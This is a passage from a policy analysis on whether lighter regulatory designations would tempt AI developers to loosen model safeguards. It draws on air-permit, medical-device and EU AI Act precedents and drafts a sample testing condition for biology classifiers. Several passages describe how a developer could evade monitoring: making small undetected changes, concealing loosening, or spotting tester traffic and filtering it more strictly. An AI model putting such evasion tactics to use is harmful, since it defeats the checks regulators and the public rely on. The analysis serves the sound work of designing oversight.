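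A lighter designation could make rollback less likely by giving the developer something valuable to lose, but only if the developer would lose it when caught. If the status is unconditional, *L* no longer matters and the two classes differ only in the chance of detection. Developers in the lighter class report less, so *p* is probably lower than *q*, which makes rollback more likely. Even if the status is conditional, much larger fines in the heavier class would reduce or reverse its advantage in deterring rollback.

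### What the calculation leaves out

The condition assumes that detection always leads to punishment. A regulator might see that a filter has become weaker but hesitate to withdraw the status because the evidence is disputed or many businesses use the model. If the regulator detects half of all rollbacks and acts on half of those, the effective value of *p* is 0.25, which is too low to meet the condition in the first example.

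It also ignores delays in detection. Suppose the amounts above cover one year and detection comes after six months, when the developer has to restore the safeguard. A developer that gets caught has saved 10 by then, but it loses 15 in fines and the remaining six months of its status, worth 25. It is 30 worse off, while a developer that escapes detection gains 20. Loosening stops being profitable when 20(1 − *p*) ≤ 30*p*, so *p* must be at least 0.40 instead of 0.31.

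A developer can also choose how far to loosen a safeguard. Suppose that dropping a filter saves 20 and carries a 40% chance of detection. The expected loss is 26, so the developer keeps the filter. If relaxing it slightly saves 8 and carries only a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss is 6.5 and the developer gains. If the regulator looks only for dramatic changes, the developer would therefore make a series of small ones.

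The formula also leaves out the option of concealment. If the developer in the last example could halve the chance of detection from 40% to 20%, its expected loss from dropping the whole filter would fall from 26 to 13. Loosening the filter and hiding the change would then be worthwhile if hiding it cost less than 7. A more valuable status also makes concealment more valuable, so a regulator cannot simply increase *L* and neglect monitoring.

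Competition affects *c*. If a rival offers an equally capable model with fewer restrictions, a developer that keeps its filter is likely to lose more users, so the saving from loosening grows even if the rules stay the same. The value of *r* can also change. A company loses reputation mostly when people find out what it did, and it pays for harm mostly when a victim can trace that harm to the model. If loosening is hard to see, *r* is probably small.

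The formula describes a single calculated decision by one company, so it doesn't cover accidents, such as an engineer switching off a filter by mistake. Some managers and staff would keep a safeguard even at a loss because they think it is right. Others might overestimate the chance of detection, or worry about it more than the average loss would justify. The regulator may also learn from experience. Economists have built models in which regulators inspect past offenders more often, so getting caught once has lasting consequences.

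Finally, the condition reflects the developer's interests, so it includes harm to other people only through liability and reputation. A weapon could do damage worth thousands of times *c*, and the developer might still profit from loosening the filter. The threat of losing *L* could also make a developer keep a filter that does little except frustrate doctors.

### How companies have changed their safety commitments

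AI companies have revised their safety commitments several times since 2025, usually with an explanation. None of the changes below followed a lighter designation, so they can help show why commitments change but not whether a designation would cause a developer to loosen its safeguards.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys any model with "High" capability, such as one that gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The revised text allows OpenAI to lower this requirement if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a model of High or greater capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.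 OpenAI reasons that a poorly guarded rival model raises the risk to the world and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision.

This provision only permits a change. It would stop two companies with the same rule from lowering their safeguards in turn, since the one with weaker protection could not meet the last requirement. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the requirements, and a rival with almost no safeguards would set a very low minimum. The main difficulty for a regulator is that the developer does not control the trigger. A developer could be sincere about its safeguards when it receives a lighter designation and still weaken them a year later because of what a competitor did.

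The same revision tightened some parts of the framework and relaxed others. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised stronger requirements for showing that safeguards sufficiently reduce risk. OpenAI also gave AI self-improvement its own category. But it stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because it thought the risk did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would instead address persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

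OpenAI announced a more visible loosening in October 2025. According to *Sam Altman Says ChatGPT Will Permit Adult Erotica After Age Checks* (eWeek, 2025), Altman said new tools had reduced the mental health risks, so the company could relax its rules "in most cases". He planned to allow erotica for verified adults from December. *Altman Pushes Back on Moral Policing as ChatGPT Prepares Adult Mode* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reported that he later called erotica only one example of a wider change and said stronger protections for teenagers and users in distress would stay. Competition may have played a part, since *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) noted that rivals including Elon Musk's xAI had already introduced more sexually explicit chatbots.

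OpenAI had tightened these controls only months before. PhilSTAR Life reports that the stricter rules came after the suicide of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents sued the company. The sequence fits the incentive condition fairly well. The death and the lawsuit presumably raised the expected loss from weak safeguards. Complaints from other users then made the strict rules seem less worthwhile, and OpenAI believed that its new tools had reduced the risk. But the comparison with safeguard rollback is loose, because these rules concerned mental health and sexual content, not the ability to make weapons or attack computer networks.

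Anthropic made the most disputed change on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in September 2023, had tied stricter safeguards to higher capability levels. Anthropic had committed to pause developing and deploying a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

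The company's main reason was a collective action problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. In February it also said that governments had been slow to act and that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had supported a long laboratory trial in biology, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models became available before such studies could finish.

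*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, describes another reason, which is especially relevant to designations. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have brought very burdensome safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. If a heavier regulatory class were burdensome, a developer would have the same incentive to conclude that its model belonged in the lighter one, and to interpret a weakened filter as harmless recalibration.

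The change was smaller in practice than it first appears. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. The pause commitment also always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and adds more if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead, whereas previously it started with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless.

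Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to think admitting the constraints was better than retaining a promise the company would not honor. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both views seem partly right. Honesty about a promise is useful to a regulator, but less so if it comes only when the promise is about to become hard to keep. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before reaching the levels where the old requirements would have been hardest to meet. Until a company reaches such levels, a commitment to future safeguards requires little of it, so the commitment should count for little when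 a regulator decides how to classify a model.

A smaller change from the previous year shows the same problem with safeguards that were about to take effect. Anthropic (2026) records in its public policy change log that on 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which covers theft of model weights. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor and activated the ASL-3 protections the same month. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the company adjusted the standard to what it could achieve. A regulator that had relied on the earlier wording would have received less protection than it expected, even though the protections were new.

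Anthropic has tightened its policy too. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises in the July policy to maintain classifiers at least as robust as its first ones and "equally or more robust measures over time". A regulator would need a fixed baseline like this to identify a rollback. But Anthropic had published nine versions of the policy by July, five of them in 2026, and could remove the promise from the tenth.

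The record probably leaves out some of the most relevant changes, because these companies all announced their changes and the argument about lighter designations is mainly about unannounced loosening. The record also has no comparison group. To measure the effect of designation, a researcher would need to follow similar developers in the lighter and heavier classes and compare how often each group weakened its safeguards.

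### Self-regulation under heavy and light surveillance

Research on air pollution offers a better comparison, although it too involves no lighter designation. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to regulate themselves. Because such commitments may be purely symbolic, Short and Toffel tested under what conditions they led to better compliance practices and results.

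They found that facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. This is evidence that *p* matters in the incentive condition. The finding about competitors also makes sense, because a firm that spends money on keeping a promise is at less of a disadvantage if its rivals cannot easily cut corners. For AI, this suggests that watching only the developers with lighter designations might not be enough.

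Facilities were more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. This result is harder to fit into the formula, in which a larger fine always makes a developer more likely to keep its safeguard. One explanation is that threats weaken people's sense that they ought to comply, and Short and Toffel do emphasise such moral motives. Another is that the facilities that volunteered without a threat were the ones that intended to follow through. If so, lighter designations could have a similar problem, because a valuable reward could also attract companies that care about the reward and not the safeguard. This is only a guess, because the finding is about threats and not rewards.

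Other differences between the facilities may also explain part of the result, since they were not randomly assigned to heavy or light surveillance. In addition, the facilities remained subject to the Clean Air Act throughout, whereas a developer with a lighter designation would be free of some duties. If anything, this difference makes the finding more worrying. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. A lighter designation that cut back testing and reporting would reduce the kind of surveillance under which facilities were most likely to keep their commitments.

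They also found that facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Before granting a lighter designation, a regulator could check whether the developer had kept its earlier safeguards in place and how it had handled past failures. Refusing a new company because it has no record would be unfair, but it might need closer monitoring for the first year.

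## Making safeguards binding conditions of the lighter designation

A developer has a reason to keep its safeguards if it would lose its lighter designation by weakening them. Whether it would lose anything depends largely on which document contains its promise, for example that its biology filter misses no more than 1% of harmful requests.

A developer that says in a blog post that it will keep its safeguards is making a public promise. Breaking that promise would damage its reputation somewhat if people found out. A consumer authority might act if the statement misled customers, but few customers lose anything when a filter is loosened.

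Putting a safeguard commitment in a published safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, makes it no easier to enforce unless a statute requires the developer to follow its own framework. California passed such a statute, SB 53, in 2025, which allowed the state's attorney general to seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But developers still wrote their own frameworks and could change them if they published the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

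In an application for a lighter designation, the sentence is a statement of fact, and the regulator can punish the developer if it was false. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. But if the filter missed only 1% on the day of the application, the developer told the truth, and loosening the filter a month later does not make the statement false.

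A safeguard commitment becomes a binding condition if the regulator writes it into the designation itself. If the commitment is that a filter will miss no more than 1% of what it should block, the regulator has to prove only that the filter misses more than that, not that anybody lied or was harmed. For a breach, the developer can be fined, lose its lighter status, or both. Commitments to a government, such as those Anthropic gave the US government in June 2026, are binding in this sense only if a law or order penalizes breaking them.

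### Air permits for "synthetic minor" plants

US air-pollution regulators have long experience with conditions of this kind. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant is a "major source", with heavier duties, if it could emit more than a certain amount of a pollutant in a year. The threshold for the main operating permit is usually 100 tons, and lower where the air is already bad. A plant that runs only part of the year can still be major, because the threshold applies to what it could emit.

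A plant above the threshold can avoid the heavier class by accepting enforceable limits that keep it below the threshold. Regulators call such a plant a "synthetic minor" source. This is a lighter designation, although it applies to a factory and not an AI model. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting* (2021) counted 27,498 synthetic minor sources and 12,282 major ones in 2019.

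The limits can apply to the plant's emissions, its production or its operation, for example its working hours or the efficiency of its pollution controls. If the plant exceeds a limit, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the state or local agency that issued the permit can order it to comply, fine it or seek criminal penalties. Private citizens can sue. Citizen suits could be useful for AI, since a regulator may hesitate to act against a popular product, but the citizens would first need evidence that a filter had become weaker.

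EPA guidance says a limit should also be enforceable in practice. The permit has to state an accurate limit, identify the equipment it covers, and set a period for measuring emissions, at most a rolling 12 months. It also has to specify how to determine whether the plant complies, including what the plant must monitor and record. In 1988 a federal court found that a blanket limit on a plant's total emissions was not enforceable in practice.

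State agencies nevertheless gave blanket limits to most wood pellet plants. A typical permit required the plant to emit less than 249 tons of volatile organic compounds a year but did not limit production. The Environmental Integrity Project, a nonprofit, examined 21 plants in 2018 and found that seven had exceeded their limits. Another four had permits that did not require the necessary pollution controls. A condition requiring an AI developer to "maintain effective biology safeguards" would have the same weakness, because an inspector would have nothing to measure.

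The inspector general, the EPA's internal watchdog, reviewed 30 permits at 16 natural gas facilities in Colorado and Oklahoma. It found that 23 of them fell short of the guidance. The permits contained 523 limits, and the auditors found that:

- 96 lacked the documents needed to check whether the limit was accurate (the summary of the audit gives 102 of 529);
- 25 had an unsuitable time period;
- 26 did not say how to determine compliance;
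- 55 did not require enough monitoring to show that the pollution controls worked as well as the permit assumed.

The auditors picked two states with many such facilities, and plants whose potential emissions were near or above the threshold, so the national figures could be better or worse. They found that an inspector would often have been unable to tell whether these plants had broken their limits, but they did not show that the plants had.

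In one example from the audit, a facility's classification depends on a single assumption. The facility would emit 1,127 tons a year without controls. It installs a device that burns off the gas, and the permit assumes that the device destroys 95% of it. That leaves 56 tons, well below the 100-ton threshold for a major source. If the device destroyed only 91%, the facility would emit 101 tons and be a major source. In 2014, EPA researchers found a device at one of eight sites destroying 60% of the gas, a rate that would leave this facility emitting about 450 tons.

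Most permits for these devices required the operator to check that the pilot light was on and to look for smoke. Checking the pilot is useful because the device destroys no gas when the pilot is out, but the check does not show whether a lit device destroys 95% of the gas or 60%.

AI regulators would need both kinds of check too. The equivalent of looking at the pilot light is to send the model an obviously harmful request and see whether the classifier reacts. That test could have revealed within days that Anthropic's biology classifiers were not running on its human feedback platforms, provided that the tester knew to include those platforms. It would not reveal that a classifier's miss rate had risen from 1% to 10%, so someone would also have to send many requests and count the misses. This should be easier than measuring gas at a remote well with no electricity, which was the EPA's main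 difficulty.

The EPA agreed to all of its inspector general's recommendations, including a regular review of sample permits. A later audit by the same office found that, since at least 2006, the EPA had not even ensured that two large agencies, in Texas and southern California, identified which of their synthetic minor sources were closest to the major-source threshold.

### Once in, always in

A synthetic minor plant must stay below the threshold, but it may be able to pollute more than it did in the heavier class. The EPA has changed its policy several times on whether to allow this for hazardous air pollutants such as benzene.

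A plant is a major source of these pollutants if it could emit 10 tons a year of any one of them or 25 tons of any combination. It must then meet strict standards based on the best-controlled plants in its industry, and doing so often brings its emissions below the threshold. If the plant can then move to the lighter class, it no longer has to meet the standards that got it there, and could let its emissions rise again to just under the threshold. The worry about safeguard rollback in AI models is almost exactly the same.

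In May 1995 the EPA adopted a policy called "once in, always in," under which a major source remained one permanently after the first date for complying with the strict standards. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources* describes the later changes. In January 2018 the EPA withdrew the policy and allowed a plant to reclassify at any time if it accepted an enforceable limit below the threshold. It made this a formal rule in 2020. In September 2024 it restored part of the old policy for seven pollutants that persist in the environment and accumulate in living things. Plants emitting these pollutants had to keep meeting the strict standards even if they reclassified.

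Congress then repealed the 2024 rule, by 52 votes to 46 in the Senate and 216 to 212 in the House, and President Trump signed the repeal on 20 June 2025. The EPA reinstated the 2020 rule in January 2026, and legal challenges to it were still pending in February. The repeal also limits later administrations, because an agency may not reissue a rule repealed in this way "in substantially the same form" (Hart-Curran, 2026, *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*).

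The two sides disagree about whether reclassification increases pollution. The Environmental Defense Fund's *House Votes to Undo Industrial Air Pollution Protections* calls it a loophole that lets industrial facilities pollute more. Supporters of repealing the 2024 rule argued that a plant has little reason to invest in cleaner equipment if it stays in the heavier class regardless. The Office of Senator John Curtis, who sponsored the repeal, said the rule discouraged efforts to reduce emissions. In the House debate, a supporter complained that a facility remained a major source under the rule even after investing heavily (Congressional Record, 2025). This overstates the rule's reach, because it applied to only seven pollutants.

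Both sides could be right about different plants. A plant that emits 12 tons of a pollutant might invest in getting below 10. Another that the strict standards had brought down to 2 tons might let its emissions rise again to 9. In its analysis of the 2020 rule, the EPA estimated that the rule would add between 919 and 1,258 tons of hazardous pollutants a year, about as much as 37 to 50 plants each emitting 25 tons. This estimate deserves some weight because the EPA was proposing to allow reclassification at the time. To outweigh it, supporters would have to show that other plants would cut emissions by more than that to qualify.

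An AI regulator would face the same choice when it sets a limit. Suppose the lighter class is open to any model whose filter misses at most 1% of harmful requests, and a developer qualifies with a filter that misses 0.3%. A limit of 1% would allow the developer to let through more than three times as many harmful requests as it did when it qualified. A limit of 0.3% would require the developer to maintain what it demonstrated, but would give the next applicant a reason to demonstrate only what it needs to qualify. A limit somewhat above the demonstrated rate seems the best compromise.

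### Special controls on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Devices in class III, the most strictly regulated, generally need the agency's approval before sale. Class II devices need more than the general rules but are understood well enough for the FDA to write "special controls" for them, such as performance standards, patient registries or follow-up studies. When the FDA moves a device from class III to class II because special controls can manage its risks, the device receives a lighter designation with conditions, although these mostly concern injury and ineffective treatment, not misuse.

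For example, the FDA moved certain shortwave therapy machines, which treat pain and swelling after surgery, into class II in an order published in the Federal Register (2015). The special controls included testing, a summary of clinical evidence and instructions on the label. One industry commenter wanted the FDA to drop the requirement for clinical data. The FDA refused because its advisory panel had serious concerns about the existing studies. The agency gave manufacturers already selling the machines one year to show that they complied.

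A manufacturer that fails to comply with its device's special controls can lose the right to sell it. Citing section 501(f)(1)(B) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA warned that it may consider such a device "adulterated", which here does not mean contaminated, and that sales would then have to stop. The FDA (2025) used the same provision in a letter to Technological Medical Advancements, which was selling devices without the required premarket approval. So a device that fails its special controls seems to face the same charge as a class III device that never got approval. An AI law could similarly apply the heavier class's duties to any model that fails its conditions, without the regulator having to reclassify it first.

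The FDA can also put different uses of one device in different classes. According to RAPS's *FDA Reclassifies Some ECT Devices*, it did this with electroconvulsive therapy machines, moving two uses to the lower class with special controls while still requiring premarket approval for most others. This resembles a regulator classifying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 separately even though they share one underlying model.

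Special controls have been weaker in practice than in principle. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) found that only about 15% of class II device types had any. Many of those were guidance documents that bound neither the FDA nor manufacturers. To seize a device or obtain an injunction, the FDA had to persuade the Justice Department to take the case and then win in federal court. The FDA reported 13 seizures and 12 injunctions for devices between fiscal years 2001 and 2008. These figures are old, and many companies presumably complied after a warning. But a process this slow would work poorly for AI, because a developer can change a filter in a day. An AI regulator should be able to suspend the lighter status on its own authority and let the developer appeal.

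### Binding commitments under Article 93(3)

The EU's AI Act already provides a way to make a developer's promises legally binding. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict or withdraw a model. Before it does so, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If, during that dialogue, the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, paragraph 3 lets the Commission make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

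This ends the Commission's case, but the provider stays in the systemic-risk class with all its duties, so its designation is no lighter. The Commission also could not use paragraph 3 to hold a model outside that class to its safeguards, because only providers of systemic-risk models can offer these commitments. But the procedure could be adapted so that a developer proposes the safeguards it wants the regulator to rely on, and the regulator writes them into the designation.

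The Act should be clearer about the penalty for breaking a commitment. Article 101 allows fines for infringing the Act, withholding or misstating information, refusing access to a model, and ignoring a measure requested under Article 93. It does not list breaking a commitment that the Commission has made binding. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, does treat this as non-compliance (Prighter, *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*).

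The Commission could argue that a binding commitment counts as a requested measure. It could also formally request the same measure and fine the provider if it ignores the request, but this would take longer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, at least lets the Commission reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments. A new law on lighter designations should avoid the problem by naming the breach as an offence.

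The Digital Services Act also offers a working example. In June 2025 the European Commission accepted commitments from the shopping platform AliExpress on matters such as illegal products and the identity of sellers. According to the Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025), any breach of them is automatically a breach of the Act and can lead to a fine. The commitments last five years. AliExpress reports to an independent monitoring trustee, who gives the Commission an opinion at set dates and whenever something looks wrong.

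Such commitments appeal to companies because they can replace a fine. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* reports that the Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for breaching its transparency duties, while TikTok settled a case about advertising transparency with binding commitments. But the regulator may accept too little. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, warns that if the first dialogues under the AI Act produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation. The Commission's summary of the AliExpress commitments is somewhat vague in this way. It mentions "robust" screening and "enhanced" verification, but no maximum number of illegal listings that may get past the screening.

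### A sample condition for a biology classifier

A more precise condition for a biology classifier might read as follows, with illustrative numbers for a developer whose classifier missed about 0.5% of harmful requests when the developer applied for the lighter designation.

1. The developer shall run the classifier on every route by which users, customers or contractors can reach the model, except those the regulator has exempted in writing.
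2. An independent tester, chosen by the regulator and paid by the developer, shall hold a secret set of 1,000 harmful requests on each of three subjects named in the designation. At least half shall look like ordinary research. The tester shall replace a third of them every quarter.
3. The classifier shall miss no more than 15 of the 1,000 requests on any subject. A miss is a request that the full model receives, even if the developer has since decided to allow that kind of request.
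4. The tester shall run the full test every quarter and after every change to the classifier. It shall check every day that the classifier is running on each route.
5. If the classifier fails on a subject, the developer shall within two days block that subject entirely or restore the last version that passed. The tester shall test the failed version again with 1,000 new requests.
6. If it fails again and the developer had changed it since the last pass, the lighter designation ends and the developer pays a fine. If the developer had not changed it, the developer has 30 days to repair it, and the subject stays blocked until the repaired version passes.

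The last clause separates rollback from erosion, after which a developer has to repair the filter but keeps its status.

The limit of 15 allows for luck. A classifier with a true miss rate of exactly 1% would miss ten requests on average, but more than ten in about 42% of tests. The table gives the chance of failure on one subject, assuming the test requests are independent and representative.

| True miss rate | Fails the first test | Fails both tests |
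|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Almost never |
| 1% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1.5% | 43% | 19% |
| 2% | 85% | 72% |
| 3% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With three subjects, a developer at exactly 1% on each would fail at least one first test in about 14% of quarters, but would also fail a retest in only about 0.7%. The retest therefore makes an honest developer much less likely to lose its status by chance. It also gives a developer at 2% a better chance of keeping its status, but over two quarters that developer would still fail both tests on a given subject at least once about 92% of the time.

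The results mean little if the developer knows the questions, because it could train the classifier to catch them. The Commission's procedural rules address this for its own evaluations by letting it require a provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access. But a developer that can recognise the tester's connection could apply a stricter filter to it, so the tester should send some requests through ordinary accounts. The tester would also need good security, because the test set is somewhat dangerous. A reader could learn from it what a weapons programme would want to ask.

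A developer could pass easily by blocking all biology questions, as Fable 5 nearly did at launch. The condition does not forbid this, because the developer already has a commercial reason to stop blocking harmless questions. If the regulator also wanted to protect access for doctors and students, it could add a limit on false positives.

### Naming a technology instead

The regulator could write a simpler condition: "The developer shall run the biology classifier approved in June, at the approved threshold." The developer would know exactly what it must do, and an inspector could check compliance in an afternoon by comparing software versions and settings. Nobody would have to assemble a set of dangerous questions or argue about statistics.

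However, the developer could comply while the protection got worse. If attackers learned to evade the June classifier, the developer could not improve it without breaching the condition. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier after two months, and a condition of this kind would have forbidden the change even if the new version was better. The sample condition would have allowed the change if the new classifier passed the test. The regulator would also have learned the miss rates, which Anthropic did not publish.

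The usual objection to binding conditions is that they freeze safeguards that will soon be out of date. A performance limit avoids much of this problem, but not all of it. The test set can become outdated as attackers find new ways to disguise requests, so the tester has to keep replacing the requests in it. The limit itself can also become too lenient as models grow more capable, so the developer should not be able to carry a condition over to a new model without a fresh decision.

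Freezing can favour the company as well as burden it, as it did with the gas facilities. The law requires the EPA to review its standards for equipment of this kind at least every eight years, unless it decides a review is unnecessary. One set was due for review in 2020, but the EPA had not reviewed it when the inspector general reported in July 2021. Meanwhile, EPA staff did not expect states to demand more than the federal rules did. Operators could keep relying on pilot lights and smoke checks, although the agency had known since 2014 that a device could fall far below 95%.

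Flexible wording is one remedy. The FDA first proposed that manufacturers test shortwave machines in a particular saline gel, but its 2015 order changed this to the gel "or other appropriate models". Such wording allows better methods, but in an AI law the developer alone should not decide what is appropriate. The regulator could also approve some planned changes in advance.

An expiry date would probably do more. If a condition and the lighter designation both lapsed after a year, the developer would have a strong interest in getting the condition reviewed on time. AliExpress's commitments last five years, which would be far too long for a classifier. To avoid punishing a developer for the regulator's delays, the old condition could continue for another three months if the developer had applied for renewal on time.

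Naming a specific measure still makes sense where a safeguard has no useful miss rate to test. Keeping the weights private and storing conversations for 30 days are examples, because a developer either does these things or does not. For such safeguards, a plain requirement is easier to enforce than a performance limit and is unlikely to stop the developer from adding something better.

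## Changes that must be reported or approved first

Under the sample condition for a biology classifier, the tester checks each new version only after the developer has released it. If a version fails, people may already have been using it for hours or days. The condition also covers only what the tester measures, so a developer could hold the classifier's miss rate steady while connecting the model to protein-design software or giving a hundred more customers the less filtered version. A regulator that grants a lighter designation therefore also needs a rule about which changes the developer must report and which need the regulator's approval first.

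A *material change* is one large enough to undermine the facts on which a designation rested. The regulator can test for this by asking whether it might have decided differently had it known about the change. Giving the model new tools can be material even if no safeguard is weakened. A filter change that lets through one more harmful request in 100,000 is technically a rollback, but it is probably not material. The regulator can only apply this test if it recorded the facts it relied on.

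The law can let a developer change a safeguard freely, perhaps with an entry in a log, require the developer to report the change, or forbid the change until the regulator approves it. The choice between reporting and approval matters most when the regulator is busy, because a reported change goes ahead even if the regulator never reads the report, while the old safeguard stays in place if an application for approval goes unread.

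### What AI laws require now

Paragraph 42 of the European Commission's guidelines is the closest thing in current AI law to a rule about changes after a lighter designation. It applies when a provider has persuaded the Commission to exclude its model from the systemic-risk class. The Commission's acceptance decision will require the provider to notify it again in either of two situations:

- a substantial change occurs in any of the facts on which the decision was based, or it becomes known that one will occur;
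- it becomes known that the decision was based on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

The provider must then supply all the relevant information, and the Commission may reverse its acceptance. If it does, the model becomes a systemic-risk model.

A provider that plans a substantial change must give notice before making it, because the duty begins once the provider knows the change is coming. But paragraph 42 does not define "substantial", set a deadline or require the provider to wait for a reply. The guidelines do not bind providers, but an acceptance decision presumably would, so the Commission could write a deadline and a waiting period into each decision.

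The duty to notify again under paragraph 42 would rarely apply to a loosened filter. The Commission does not accept filters as a reason to exclude a model, so a filter should not be among the facts behind a decision to exclude one. The duty is more likely to apply to changes in capability. The Commission advises providers to describe the tools they expect the model to use. If a provider said its model would work without tools and later let it run laboratory software, for example, the provider would probably have to notify again.

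Providers in the heavier class have more detailed duties if they sign the EU's voluntary code, which they can use to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires each signatory to write a Model Report that justifies why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must finish the update and a full new risk assessment before the change reaches the market.

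Measure 7.7 gives the signatory five business days after confirming the update to show it to the AI Office. A company could therefore confirm an update on a Monday morning, release the change that afternoon and give the AI Office access the following Monday. The company can delay access by up to 15 business days if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith and it promptly sends an interim report with its main reasons. The code usefully makes the company think a change through before releasing it, but the AI Office may read the reasoning only after users have the new version.

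It is also unclear how well Measure 7.6 covers weakened safeguards. Its examples include further training, new tools and serious incidents, but not a looser filter. In Measure 1.3, Samwald and colleagues do list safeguards becoming "materially less effective" as a reason for a company to reassess its overall safety framework. A provider might also argue that a separate classifier is not part of the model, so changing it is not a "deliberate change to a model". That argument seems weak, because signatories are supposed to consider the surrounding software when they assess risk under the code.

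Measure 7.2 is a better solution because it requires the Model Report to list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The signatory must update the report if one of them occurs. For example, if a signatory lists "the classifier misses more than 1% of harmful virology requests", switching to a classifier that exceeds that rate clearly requires an update. A regulator could require a similar list from every applicant for a lighter designation.

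### State laws in the US

California, New York and Illinois all have rules about changes to frontier models. At least California and New York define these models by a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. None of the three states' rules is tied to a lighter designation based on safeguards.

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers to report two kinds of change. A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish any material modification to its safety framework within 30 days, with a justification. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers, among other things, the model's intended uses and the general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

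The law leaves the developer to decide which changes count. It does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, or a substantial modification to a model. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes this as part of a deliberate approach in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check the claims.

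A company could probably loosen a classifier without triggering either duty, because neither the text of its framework nor the model's weights would change. Loosening the classifier would break the law if the framework promised a certain strength, but a breach would be hard to prove if the framework was vaguely worded. Companies publish the reports on their websites, whereas the EU requires disclosure directly to regulators, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Researchers and journalists can therefore read the reports, but no official has to respond to them.

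New York's version is the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Its rules on frameworks and modified models are nearly the same as California's, including the 30-day deadline. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the March amendment brought the two laws closer by adopting California's revenue threshold for large developers and cutting the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation.

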